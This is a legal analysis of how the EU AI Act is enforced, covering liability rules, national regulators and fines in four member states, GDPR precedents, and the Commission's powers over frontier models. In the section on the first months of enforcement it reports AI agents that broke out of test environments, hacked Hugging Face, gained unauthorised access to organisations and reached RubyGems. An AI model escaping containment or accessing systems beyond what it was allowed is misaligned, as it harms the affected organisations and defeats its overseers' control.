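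Even so, the claim may not be worth bringing. Italian courts have compensated job candidates for a lost chance since the 1980s, but they award only a share of what the candidate could have gained. If each of the 50 interviewees had an equal chance and the job paid €30,000 a year, the lost chance of a year's pay would be worth €600. An expert report on the software would cost far more. The new rules are more likely to matter if many applicants sue together, which Italy's class action procedure allows.

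If the software had marked down women for taking maternity leave, the two countries would differ much less. In every member state, EU equality law requires the defendant to disprove discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it.

In December 2026 the AI Act's testing rules do not yet bind the vendor, so a court has no breach from which to presume causation. An Italian judge can already order disclosure, but the vendor may never have created the records. The presumption can already apply to duties that are in force. For example, the Act has banned emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, and the Commission reads that ban as covering recruitment. An applicant whom software rejected for looking nervous in a video interview could therefore rely on the presumption.

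### Meta's case for a safe harbour

Meta told the Italian parliament that a company could comply fully with the AI Act, obtain certification, maintain strong safeguards and still lose a civil case. It argued that disclosure orders, the treatment of allegations as admitted and the rule on compliance together leave defendants with no workable defence.

If a firm has breached no duty under the AI Act, the presumption of causation does not apply, and the claimant must prove fault and causation in the ordinary way. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, compliance is a defence for a manufacturer only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect.

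Meta proposed a rebuttable presumption that compliant defendants are not at fault. This would change little in most non-contractual claims, because the claimant already has to prove fault. It would matter more in contract cases, where Italian law generally requires the party that failed to perform to show that it was not responsible.

A full safe harbour would be hard to justify for the screening software. Providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the vendor could protect itself from liability with its own assessment. The applicant would have to show that this assessment was wrong, but cannot see the test records without a court order.

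Meta has a better argument when it complains that even a minor technical breach triggers the presumption. Suppose the vendor had tested its software properly but forgotten to register it in the EU database. Read literally, draft Article 18 would presume that the missing registration caused the rejection. The vendor could easily rebut this, but it should not have to. A judge might avoid the result through draft Article 16, which limits the presumption to damage that "derives" from a breach. However, that wording seems to assume the causal link that the presumption is meant to supply.

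Meta's solution was to require proof of a "serious incident", as the AI Act defines it, and of damage that normally results from breaching the duty in question. The serious incident requirement would exclude the applicant with the two-column CV, since the definition covers events such as death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights law. Meta presented its amendment as consistent with the Product Liability Directive, which has no such requirement. Requiring typical damage is reasonable, and resembles the withdrawn proposal's condition that the duty be meant to prevent the damage that occurred. If typical damage were the only added requirement, the forgotten registration would not trigger the presumption, but the failure to test the CV layout still would.

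## Differences in national enforcement and penalties

A company that breaks the same article of the AI Act in Italy and Germany can face different regulators, investigations and fines, even if neither country has added a duty of its own. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concluded that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do.

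The exact share depends on what is counted. Schrepel includes bills that are not yet law, and some statutes, such as Italy's Law 132/2025, both apply the Act and add to it. "More than half" may also leave a large minority of laws that do something else. But other research supports the general point. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello examined how all 27 member states implement four EU digital laws, including the AI Act. They describe an "enforcement patchwork" in which governments sometimes assign enforcement to authorities with little connection to the subject and adjust their efforts to domestic politics.

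### What Articles 70, 77 and 99 leave open

The Act gives national authorities many responsibilities but does not set a minimum number of staff. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 national responsibilities, of which 55 are categories of enforcement activity. Article 70 requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, can then discuss the reports and recommend improvements.

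Article 70 requires authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias. Lawyers disagree about whether this means the "complete independence" that EU law demands of data protection authorities, as Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains. Article 74(8) resolves this for high-risk AI in policing, border control, courts and elections by requiring states to choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. The Court of Justice interprets complete independence strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany for placing some of its data protection authorities under government oversight.

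Article 77 gives equality bodies, ombudsmen and other bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents about AI systems. All 27 states have named such bodies, but the Future of Life Institute found one each in Hungary and Latvia and 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. These bodies could originally demand the documents directly, but under the Digital Omnibus they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain them from the company if necessary. In June 2026 Austria had 19 of these bodies but no market surveillance authority.

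Article 99 sets no minimum fines, and it leaves penalties for some breaches and for public bodies largely to the states.

### National laws up to December 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and set penalties. A week before the deadline, 21 had not submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025). In June 2026, the research firm Cullen International (2026) found national AI laws in force in only four of the 21 states it surveyed (Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia) and bills in ten others.

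At least five states had a national AI law by December 2026, including Germany, whose law took effect on 29 July. Poland may also have one, since its lower house passed a bill on 11 June. Italy completed its framework with Decree 179/2026 in October.

A government can also name authorities without a general AI law, as Hungary did by decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, which is why the Future of Life Institute's June count was higher, at nine states with both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Germany brings this to at least ten. The Commission's public list lags behind these decisions. In March 2026 it gave contact points for only eight states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

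Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, wrote to member states to ask for full lists of authorities and give instructions for notifying penalties. In *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission also warns that it may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name an authority.

Estimates of the number of authorities enforcing the EU AI Act differ widely. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. The law firm CMS puts the number of AI market surveillance authorities in the EU at about 2,000 (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*), because regulators of products such as toys and lifts also become AI regulators when those products contain AI. Cabas Arráiz's list must leave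 out many authorities, since Ireland alone has named 15. The CMS figure is closer to what a manufacturer will encounter, although a company that sells only chatbots will deal with far fewer authorities.

### Four national designs

| | Italy | Germany | Spain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main market surveillance authority | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | Spanish Agency for the Supervision of AI (AESIA) | None; 15 existing bodies share the work |
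| Contact point | ACN | Bundesnetzagentur | AESIA | Enterprise minister, until a National AI Office takes over |
| Notifying authority | Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) | Mostly existing product authorities | Directorate-General for AI (proposed) | Two ministers and two regulators |
| Rules on penalties | Decree 179/2026 | Law of July 2026 | Bill, as of June 2026 | Bill, as of June 2026 |

**Italy**'s Law 132/2025 gave the main roles to two government agencies. ACN supervises AI systems and handles sanctions, while AgID oversees conformity assessment bodies. Decree 179/2026 covers the agencies' powers and the sanctions. The banking, securities and insurance regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. Law 132/2025 provided hardly any new money, so the agencies were expected to manage with their existing staff and budgets.

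The main objection to ACN and AgID is that both are too close to the government. The Prime Minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, whereas parliament elects the members of Italy's data protection authority. ACN may therefore have to investigate a ministry run by a member of the Prime Minister's own cabinet. According to the law firm DLA Piper, AgID must also promote innovation, which creates a further conflict. The Commission criticised the authorities' lack of independence when it examined the Italian bill in 2024.

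Italy can reply that Article 70 does not require a body outside government, and that a recital of the Act allows any kind of public entity. This defence is reasonable for ordinary commercial software but fails for AI in policing, border control and the courts, where ACN would not meet the conditions of Article 74(8).

**Germany** chose a more complicated structure in its *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, published on 28 July. The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, existing product authorities supervise AI in products such as medical devices, and each of the 16 federal states (Länder) chooses who supervises its own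 public bodies. The Länder also supervise the media's use of AI for journalism and advertising.

Cabas Arráiz classes Germany as centralised, which fits this law poorly. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, wanted to give the Bundesnetzagentur responsibility for product-related AI as well, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). The final law left that responsibility with the product authorities. A new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur advises the other authorities and encourages them to interpret the Act consistently, but Simmons & Simmons point out that nobody can impose a binding solution if they disagree. The Act's application can therefore vary within Germany too.

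For sensitive uses such as policing and border control, the law creates a special chamber that takes no instructions. Its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The digital ministry oversees their other work on AI, so their independence depends on keeping the two roles apart. The chamber's remit is limited because most German police officers work for the Länder, and each Land's own authority is responsible for its police force's use of AI. The chamber also may not review whether an individual order for facial recognition was lawful.

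The rule on federal tax offices is harder to defend because it does not seem to satisfy even the weaker reading of Article 70. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a tax office has breached the AI Act, it may act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they do not agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which decides whether to act against its own administration.

Germany is also the only one of the four states with a detailed public estimate of its staffing needs. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 43 posts, including about ten for internal services. It planned another 13 posts at the Federal Office for Information Security, eight at a technical agency for the security services and five at the institute for occupational safety. It put the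 total cost to public administration at €49 million a year, of which the Länder and municipalities would pay about two thirds. These estimates date from March 2026, and the authorities' funding depends on annual budgets.

**Spain** created AESIA in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, but Spain's rules on fines were still in a bill in June 2026. DLA Piper's survey from autumn 2025 counted 21 supporting authorities alongside AESIA, with roles for the data protection authority, the competition authority and the electoral commission. AESIA's independence is also questionable, because its statute makes the state secretary for AI, a member of the government's digital ministry, the agency's president.

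Ireland relied entirely on existing bodies to enforce the Act. In September 2025, after naming 15 authorities, the government described Ireland as one of the few states fully ready for enforcement (Euronews, 2025). This overstated its readiness, since Cullen International still listed Ireland's rules on sanctions as a proposal nine months later. The government had planned to open a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the 15 bodies and take over as contact point.

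The advantage of the Irish design is that a bank, for example, deals with a regulator that already understands banking. The disadvantage is that small regulators may each need AI experts, whom the private sector pays far better. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* lists the enterprise minister as both a competent authority and a notifying authority. The minister's department exists partly to attract technology companies to Ireland.

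### Different fines for the same breach

German authorities can impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum for banned practices and breaches of most high-risk duties. The German law sets its own limit of €50,000 for several duties without an EU maximum, including giving regulators access to a high-risk system's logs and assessing the system's effect on fundamental rights. It lists no fine for other duties without an EU maximum, such as supporting AI literacy.

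The AI Office has much wider powers over the systems the Digital Omnibus assigned to it. It can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, even one that Article 99 does not list.

| Breach by a provider | Maximum fine from a German authority | Maximum fine from the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Not marking AI-generated content | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
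| Refusing access to a high-risk system's logs | €50,000 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Not supporting AI literacy | None listed | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

In Germany, the penalty for refusing to hand over the logs of a high-risk recruitment tool can depend on whose language model the tool uses. If a company built the tool on another firm's model, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the company and can fine it up to €50,000. If the company used its own model, it deals with the AI Office instead. With a turnover of €10 billion, it could then face a fine of €300 million, plus daily penalties until it cooperates. The Bundesnetzagentur could also order a company to comply and enforce that order, which partly makes up for the lower fine. But a €50,000 fine will hardly deter a large company that wants to conceal what its logs show.

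Germany's lack of a specific penalty for violating the AI literacy obligation may breach Article 99, which requires penalties for any infringement of the Act. The government could argue that warnings and orders are enough, since the Act allows non-monetary measures.

Spain would have more levels of fines. When presenting its draft law in March 2025, the government announced fines of €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of worldwide turnover, for failing to label AI-generated content. The EU AI Act sets a higher maximum, €15 million or 3%, but no minimum. Under these plans, Spain's fines could be higher than Germany's for minor labelling failures and lower for serious ones.

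National penalties differ most for public bodies. German law rules out fines against them. Simmons & Simmons consider this questionable because Article 99(8) tells states to decide "to what extent" public bodies face fines, while the GDPR lets them decide "whether and to what extent". The wording supports the objection, although Germany can answer that the extent may be zero. The exemption matters in practice because public authorities are the main group that must assess effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. In Germany, a private insurer that skips this assessment can be fined up to €50,000, but a job centre cannot be fined.

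The other three states may treat their public bodies as they do under data protection law. Spain reprimands most of them. Ireland caps fines at €1 million for public bodies that do not compete with private companies. Italy fines ministries, hospitals and town councils much as it fines companies.

### How the EU tries to align enforcement

The AI Board is the main forum for national authorities. Each member state sends one representative for a three-year term, and the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor attend as observers. A permanent subgroup lets market surveillance and notifying authorities compare cases. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, but it cannot order a national authority to open a case or change a fine.

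Commission guidelines have a similar weakness, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect. The guidelines explain how the Commission understands the Act, including its bans and high-risk rules. Member states must take them into account when setting penalties, and a regulator that departs from them will probably have to explain why in court. The Omnibus requires further guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the Act fits with product safety law.

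The Act is stricter when an authority restricts a system. Suppose a Spanish authority finds that an Irish company's software monitors the emotions of call-centre staff in Madrid, a practice banned by Article 5:

1. The authority orders the company to correct the problem, normally within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company does not, the authority bans the software in Spain and informs the Commission and the other member states.
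3. The Commission and the other authorities have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and the other states must also restrict the software.
4. If Ireland objects, the Commission decides within 60 days of the notification. If it agrees with Spain, every state must restrict the software. If it agrees with Ireland, Spain must lift its ban.

For other breaches, the deadlines are three months for objections and six months for the Commission's decision.

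This procedure can make one national decision apply across the EU within weeks. But it begins only when an authority acts, so a regulator that never carries out inspections does not trigger it. It also does not cover the size of fines. An authority must consider whether others have already fined the company for the same infringement, but no one at EU level can raise a fine that is too low.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reports that governments are also struggling with everyday coordination because of their different structures and limited capacity. Officials hope the national contact points and stronger EU coordination will help, but they do not expect a quick solution.

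The Digital Omnibus avoids differences in national enforcement for some systems by moving their supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office can inspect the premises of the companies it supervises, accept binding commitments from them and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The office still depends on the member states in practice. National authorities must help with inspections, and the office must tell the authority concerned before it takes a system off that country's market.

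The transfer may leave some national authorities less well informed. Providers of high-risk systems normally report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, they report to the AI Office instead, which must pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an incident in Portugal involves a provider based in Dublin, the amended Act therefore requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one, though it would be wise to inform both.

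### The record of data protection law

The same GDPR has applied in every member state since May 2018, but its enforcement has varied greatly. In its 2024 report on the GDPR, the Commission counted more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion of this and Luxembourg for €746 million, compared with €197 million in Italy and about €200,000 in Estonia.

Countries rank differently by number of fines. German authorities had imposed 2,106 fines and Spanish authorities 1,596, but Finnish authorities only 20. Germany had imposed more than 100 times as many fines as Finland, with about 15 times the population.

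These figures reflect more than how strict each regulator is. Ireland's total is high because Meta, TikTok and other large technology companies have their European headquarters there, and Luxembourg's consists almost entirely of one fine against Amazon. Some authorities also prefer reprimands or orders to fines. Still, differences this large make it very unlikely that a company faces the same risk in every country for the same breach.

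The GDPR has a stronger tool against such differences than the AI Act. In cross-border cases, the authority where the company has its main establishment leads the investigation, but other authorities can object to its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the authorities, takes a binding decision. Two Irish cases show how much this can change:

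| Case | Irish authority's draft | Final fine after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

Under the AI Act, the AI Board cannot overrule a national regulator, so a regulator's draft fine of €30 million would stand unless a court changed it.

The GDPR's system is slow, however. The WhatsApp investigation began in December 2018 and ended in September 2021. Because one authority leads each case, a delay at that authority can hold up enforcement for users across the EU. The EU adopted additional procedural rules in 2025, including deadlines for cross-border investigations.

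Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not give one national authority the lead. If the Irish authority ignores a dangerous recruitment tool from Dublin, the French authority can investigate it and restrict it in France. A slow regulator therefore does less damage beyond its own borders than it would under the GDPR. The Omnibus reduces this risk further by moving supervision of many of the largest technology companies' AI systems to the AI Office.

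National authorities may act at different times or reach different conclusions about the same product. This happened under the GDPR in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority and each regulator could act alone. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks but stayed online in the other member states, where the same regulation applied. Today the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT under the AI Act, because OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and its underlying models, but the Italian authority would keep its powers under data protection law.

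## What national law can do about frontier models

National law on AI systems varies because the AI Act lets member states choose regulators and penalties and sometimes add their own rules. For general-purpose models, Chapter V of the Act sets the duties and has no clause letting member states add others. The Commission, rather than national regulators, enforces these duties and imposes the fines.

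The pre-emption argument is also harder to rebut for frontier models. The Act regulates these models, including how developers test them, so critics of the argument can't object, as they can for most AI systems, that the Act hardly regulates them. Suppose a member state required a licence to train any model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. The licence would address risks that Chapter V already requires developers to assess and reduce. The state could hardly justify it under Article 114(5) by showing that the problem was specific to its own territory, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market.

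### What developers owe under Chapter V

Every provider has basic duties to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, and meet requirements on copyright and training data. The main exception is for developers that publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) under a free licence. They need not keep the documentation or supply the information unless the model has systemic risk.

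A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. Article 55 then adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the ones the Commission named in July: cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.
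- Document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

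### What the Commission can do

Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and tells it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The next articles set out what it can do to a provider:

1. **Ask for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the model's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance.
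2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or to the source code. It must consult the AI Board first.
3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

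A provider that refuses any of this risks the same fine as one that breaches the duties themselves. Lawfare ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. They work less well once a developer has published a model's weights, since a recall cannot delete the copies people have downloaded.

National authorities have a small role in regulating models. Article 53 lets them ask a developer for its technical documentation, but only the Commission can punish a refusal. If a model's developer withholds information that a market surveillance authority needs to finish investigating a high-risk system, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Under Article 88(2), an authority may also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when the authority needs this for its own work. That article sets no deadline for an answer, whereas the AI Office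 has four months to respond to a similar request about an AI system.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The requests went to more than 30 providers.

By then, AI agents had broken out of test environments at two American labs. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The topics that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen listed in October included whether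 models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

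The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May 2026. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI's models had left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Because the Commission could not impose fines before 2 August 2026, any fine would probably have to be for OpenAI's failure to report after that date.

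Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happens during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, so it is unclear whether it applies to unreleased models. But the Commission says the duty to reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run.

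The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. OpenAI did not plan to try out its agent on Hugging Face, so the fact that the model hacked a real company does not by itself rule out the exemption. The Commission's case is much easier if the developer was already selling the model in the EU, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market.

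If the labs are right about the research exemption, they weaken their defence against national law, because the Act can hardly pre-empt rules on an activity outside its scope. A member state could then require anyone who tests a model's hacking abilities on its territory to disconnect the test computers from the internet. The Commission might answer that the EU exempted research to leave it free, and a recital about protecting scientific freedom supports that view. Such a rule would affect tests run in the EU, such as Mistral AI's in France, but not those that OpenAI or Anthropic run in California.

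### Routes left to a member state

A government worried about a frontier model has four other routes, none of which depends on enforcing Chapter V.

| Route | What the state could order | Against whom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other EU law, above all data protection | A halt to processing residents' data; in an extreme case, deletion of a model | The developer | The problem must involve personal data |
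| Criminal law | Prison, fines, exclusion from public contracts | The developer and its staff | A general-purpose model is not itself a high-risk system |
| National security | Removal from sensitive networks; export licences | Public bodies, infrastructure operators, domestic developers | EU law still limits orders to private companies |
| A national AI safety institute | Nothing | Nobody | Developers decide how much access to give |

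### Data protection: ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has repeatedly used data protection law to stop chatbots almost immediately. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. The Garante also criticised ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of any age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April after publishing more information, adding a form for objecting to the use of data in training, and asking users to confirm their age. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court.

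The DeepSeek case moved even faster. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone could still download DeepSeek's open model. The order did not affect people who ran the model on their own computers, because doing so sends no data to DeepSeek.

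The Garante could act alone against DeepSeek, as it had against OpenAI in 2023, because neither company had an establishment in the EU at the time. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Dublin, so the Irish authority now leads on its cross-border cases. Italy could still take urgent measures on its own territory, but for three months at most. A national data protection authority can therefore act most freely against companies with no European office, but these are also the hardest to fine if they ignore it.

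In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a national data protection authority may order a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if milder measures are not enough and deletion is proportionate. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so the Commission's exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, does not prevent such an order.

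As a safety tool, however, data protection law covers the wrong risks. The orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek dealt with issues such as notices, legal grounds and children's access. If a developer handles personal data correctly but its model can help someone make a biological weapon, a data protection authority has no reason to intervene. It might have one if an escaped model copied customer records from a company's servers, but it would then investigate the data breach, not the model's ability to escape.

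Other EU laws give national authorities little further power over frontier models. Consumer law lets them act against misleading claims. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers, and closed it after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), and the Commission itself supervises ChatGPT's handling of systemic risks.

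### Whether Article 437-bis reaches a model's developer

Italy's new crime of omitting safety measures covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model becomes part of one only when someone builds it into a product. Suppose a company in Bologna builds an emergency triage tool on an American developer's model. The model regularly rates chest pain in women as less urgent than it is, and a patient in Italy nearly dies.

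A prosecutor could first point out that the draft Meta quotes mentions training, and that the American developer did most of the triage tool's training. The Italian government also wanted the article to cover every operator with duties under the AI Act, which includes developers of general-purpose models. Italian criminal law would apply even though the training took place abroad, as long as part of the crime, such as its result, occurred in Italy. Italy's highest court has also accepted that foreign companies can be liable for crimes committed in the country.

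The prosecutor would struggle to show that the omitted measure was prescribed for high-risk systems, because the duties in Chapter V concern models. A model supplier's main duty for high-risk systems is in Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with the system's provider on information, technical access and other assistance. The amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute keeps general-purpose models under this rule even if they are open-source. But a duty to sign an agreement is not a technical safety measure, and Article 25 does not apply before December 2027.

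Meta objects that a developer cannot foresee the potentially unlimited malicious uses of a general-purpose system. It also fears that several companies in one group could face prosecution for the same omission, although only one of them controlled the system. The point about foreseeability is sound for a model that thousands of firms use through a standard interface, but the strength of the case depends on how close the developer was to the product:

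- If the developer only sold standard access and did not know about the triage tool, it lacks the intent or gross negligence that the crime requires.
- If the developer adapted the model for the Bologna company, knew about the fault and kept quiet, a prosecution is conceivable. The prosecutor would still need a rule that prescribed the missing measure, perhaps in medical device law.
- If the developer sold the triage tool under its own name, it is the provider of a high-risk system and Article 437-bis covers it like any other provider.

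A court should be especially wary of a charge based on poor testing of the model for systemic risks. A conviction on that basis would enforce Article 55 through an Italian prison sentence, although Article 88 makes the Commission responsible for enforcing that article. The defence could also cite Article 3(5) of Law 132/2025, which expressly rules out new obligations for general-purpose models.

Article 437-bis would be even less use against the incidents of summer 2026. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not normally count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, however dangerous it is. Ordinary computer crime law punishes breaking into other people's systems, but generally only if a person meant to do it. Unless somebody at the lab intended the break-in or knowingly accepted it, prosecutors would probably have nobody to charge.

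### National security

The AI Act does not cover national security, which is each state's sole responsibility under the EU treaty. A government can therefore decide which models its own ministries, armed forces and intelligence services use. The Czech government did not need EU approval when it barred DeepSeek's products from the state administration in July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency.

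Orders to private companies are harder to justify. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU law applies when a state makes private telephone and internet companies retain data, even for national security. A state that barred power companies from using a particular model would probably have to show that the threat was genuine and the ban proportionate. A ban on all sales of the model would need much stronger evidence, and the Commission would suspect an attempt to avoid Chapter V.

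A state can use export controls to restrict what developers on its territory send abroad. The EU regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, lets a state require a licence to export goods that are not on the common EU list if public security is at stake. France and Spain have used this clause for quantum computers. France could in principle require Mistral AI to obtain a licence before sending the weights of a dangerous model outside the EU. Mistral would not normally need a licence to send them to other member states, and France could not use export controls against an American model that reaches French users over the internet.

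### National AI safety institutes

A member state can also set up a technical institute to test models. France created one in 2025 called INESIA, which coordinates existing bodies such as the national cybersecurity agency. INESIA cannot compel developers to do anything, but such a body can still do a lot by agreement. Leading labs have let the AI Security Institute in Britain, outside the EU, test models before release.

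EU law allows a state to pay researchers to study a model. A state-funded institute can download an open model, test it without permission, publish what it finds and tell the AI Office. It can test closed models through the interface customers use, but that reveals less than the access Article 92 gives the Commission. A law that forced developers to submit models to the institute before release would very probably be invalid, because it would create a national condition for marketing.

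National institutes could also contribute to EU enforcement, since the Commission can appoint independent experts for its evaluations. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for a Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advises national authorities. Under the Omnibus, states may have to pay for this advice at the same rates as the Commission.

An institute may be the most useful of these routes for a small state, because it needs no legal power over a company in California. The Commission would struggle to ignore a well-documented finding that a model helps people attack power grids.

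### Relying on one enforcer

There are good reasons to have a single regulator for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world and cannot easily build 27 versions of it. If Spain required one safeguard and Sweden another, the developer might have to weaken one to satisfy the other, or withdraw from the smaller market. The Commission can also threaten to shut a developer out of a market of about 450 million people. Few researchers know how to test these models, and spreading them across 27 authorities to evaluate the same few products would be wasteful.

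If the AI Office misses a danger or reacts too slowly, no national authority can use Chapter V in its place. The office's small staff makes this a concern. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, in a reply to the European Parliament before August 2026, put the office's staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Germany estimated that it needed 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur alone, though that agency has no power over frontier models.

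Political pressure is another risk. The Act requires national authorities to be independent, but it places the AI Office inside the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and worries about European competitiveness. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. There is no public evidence that outside pressure has stopped a particular case, but officials could have reasons to delay one.

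The criticism now comes from the Commission's allies too. Axel Voss, a member of von der Leyen's party in Germany, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Uuk reports that the signatories also want the EU to be able to check what developers say about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare.

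The Commission says it has the means to act. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Executive Vice-President Virkkunen considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*). On staffing, she replied to Parliament that most of the safety unit has a technical background and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support. In July, she also announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which should be operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*).

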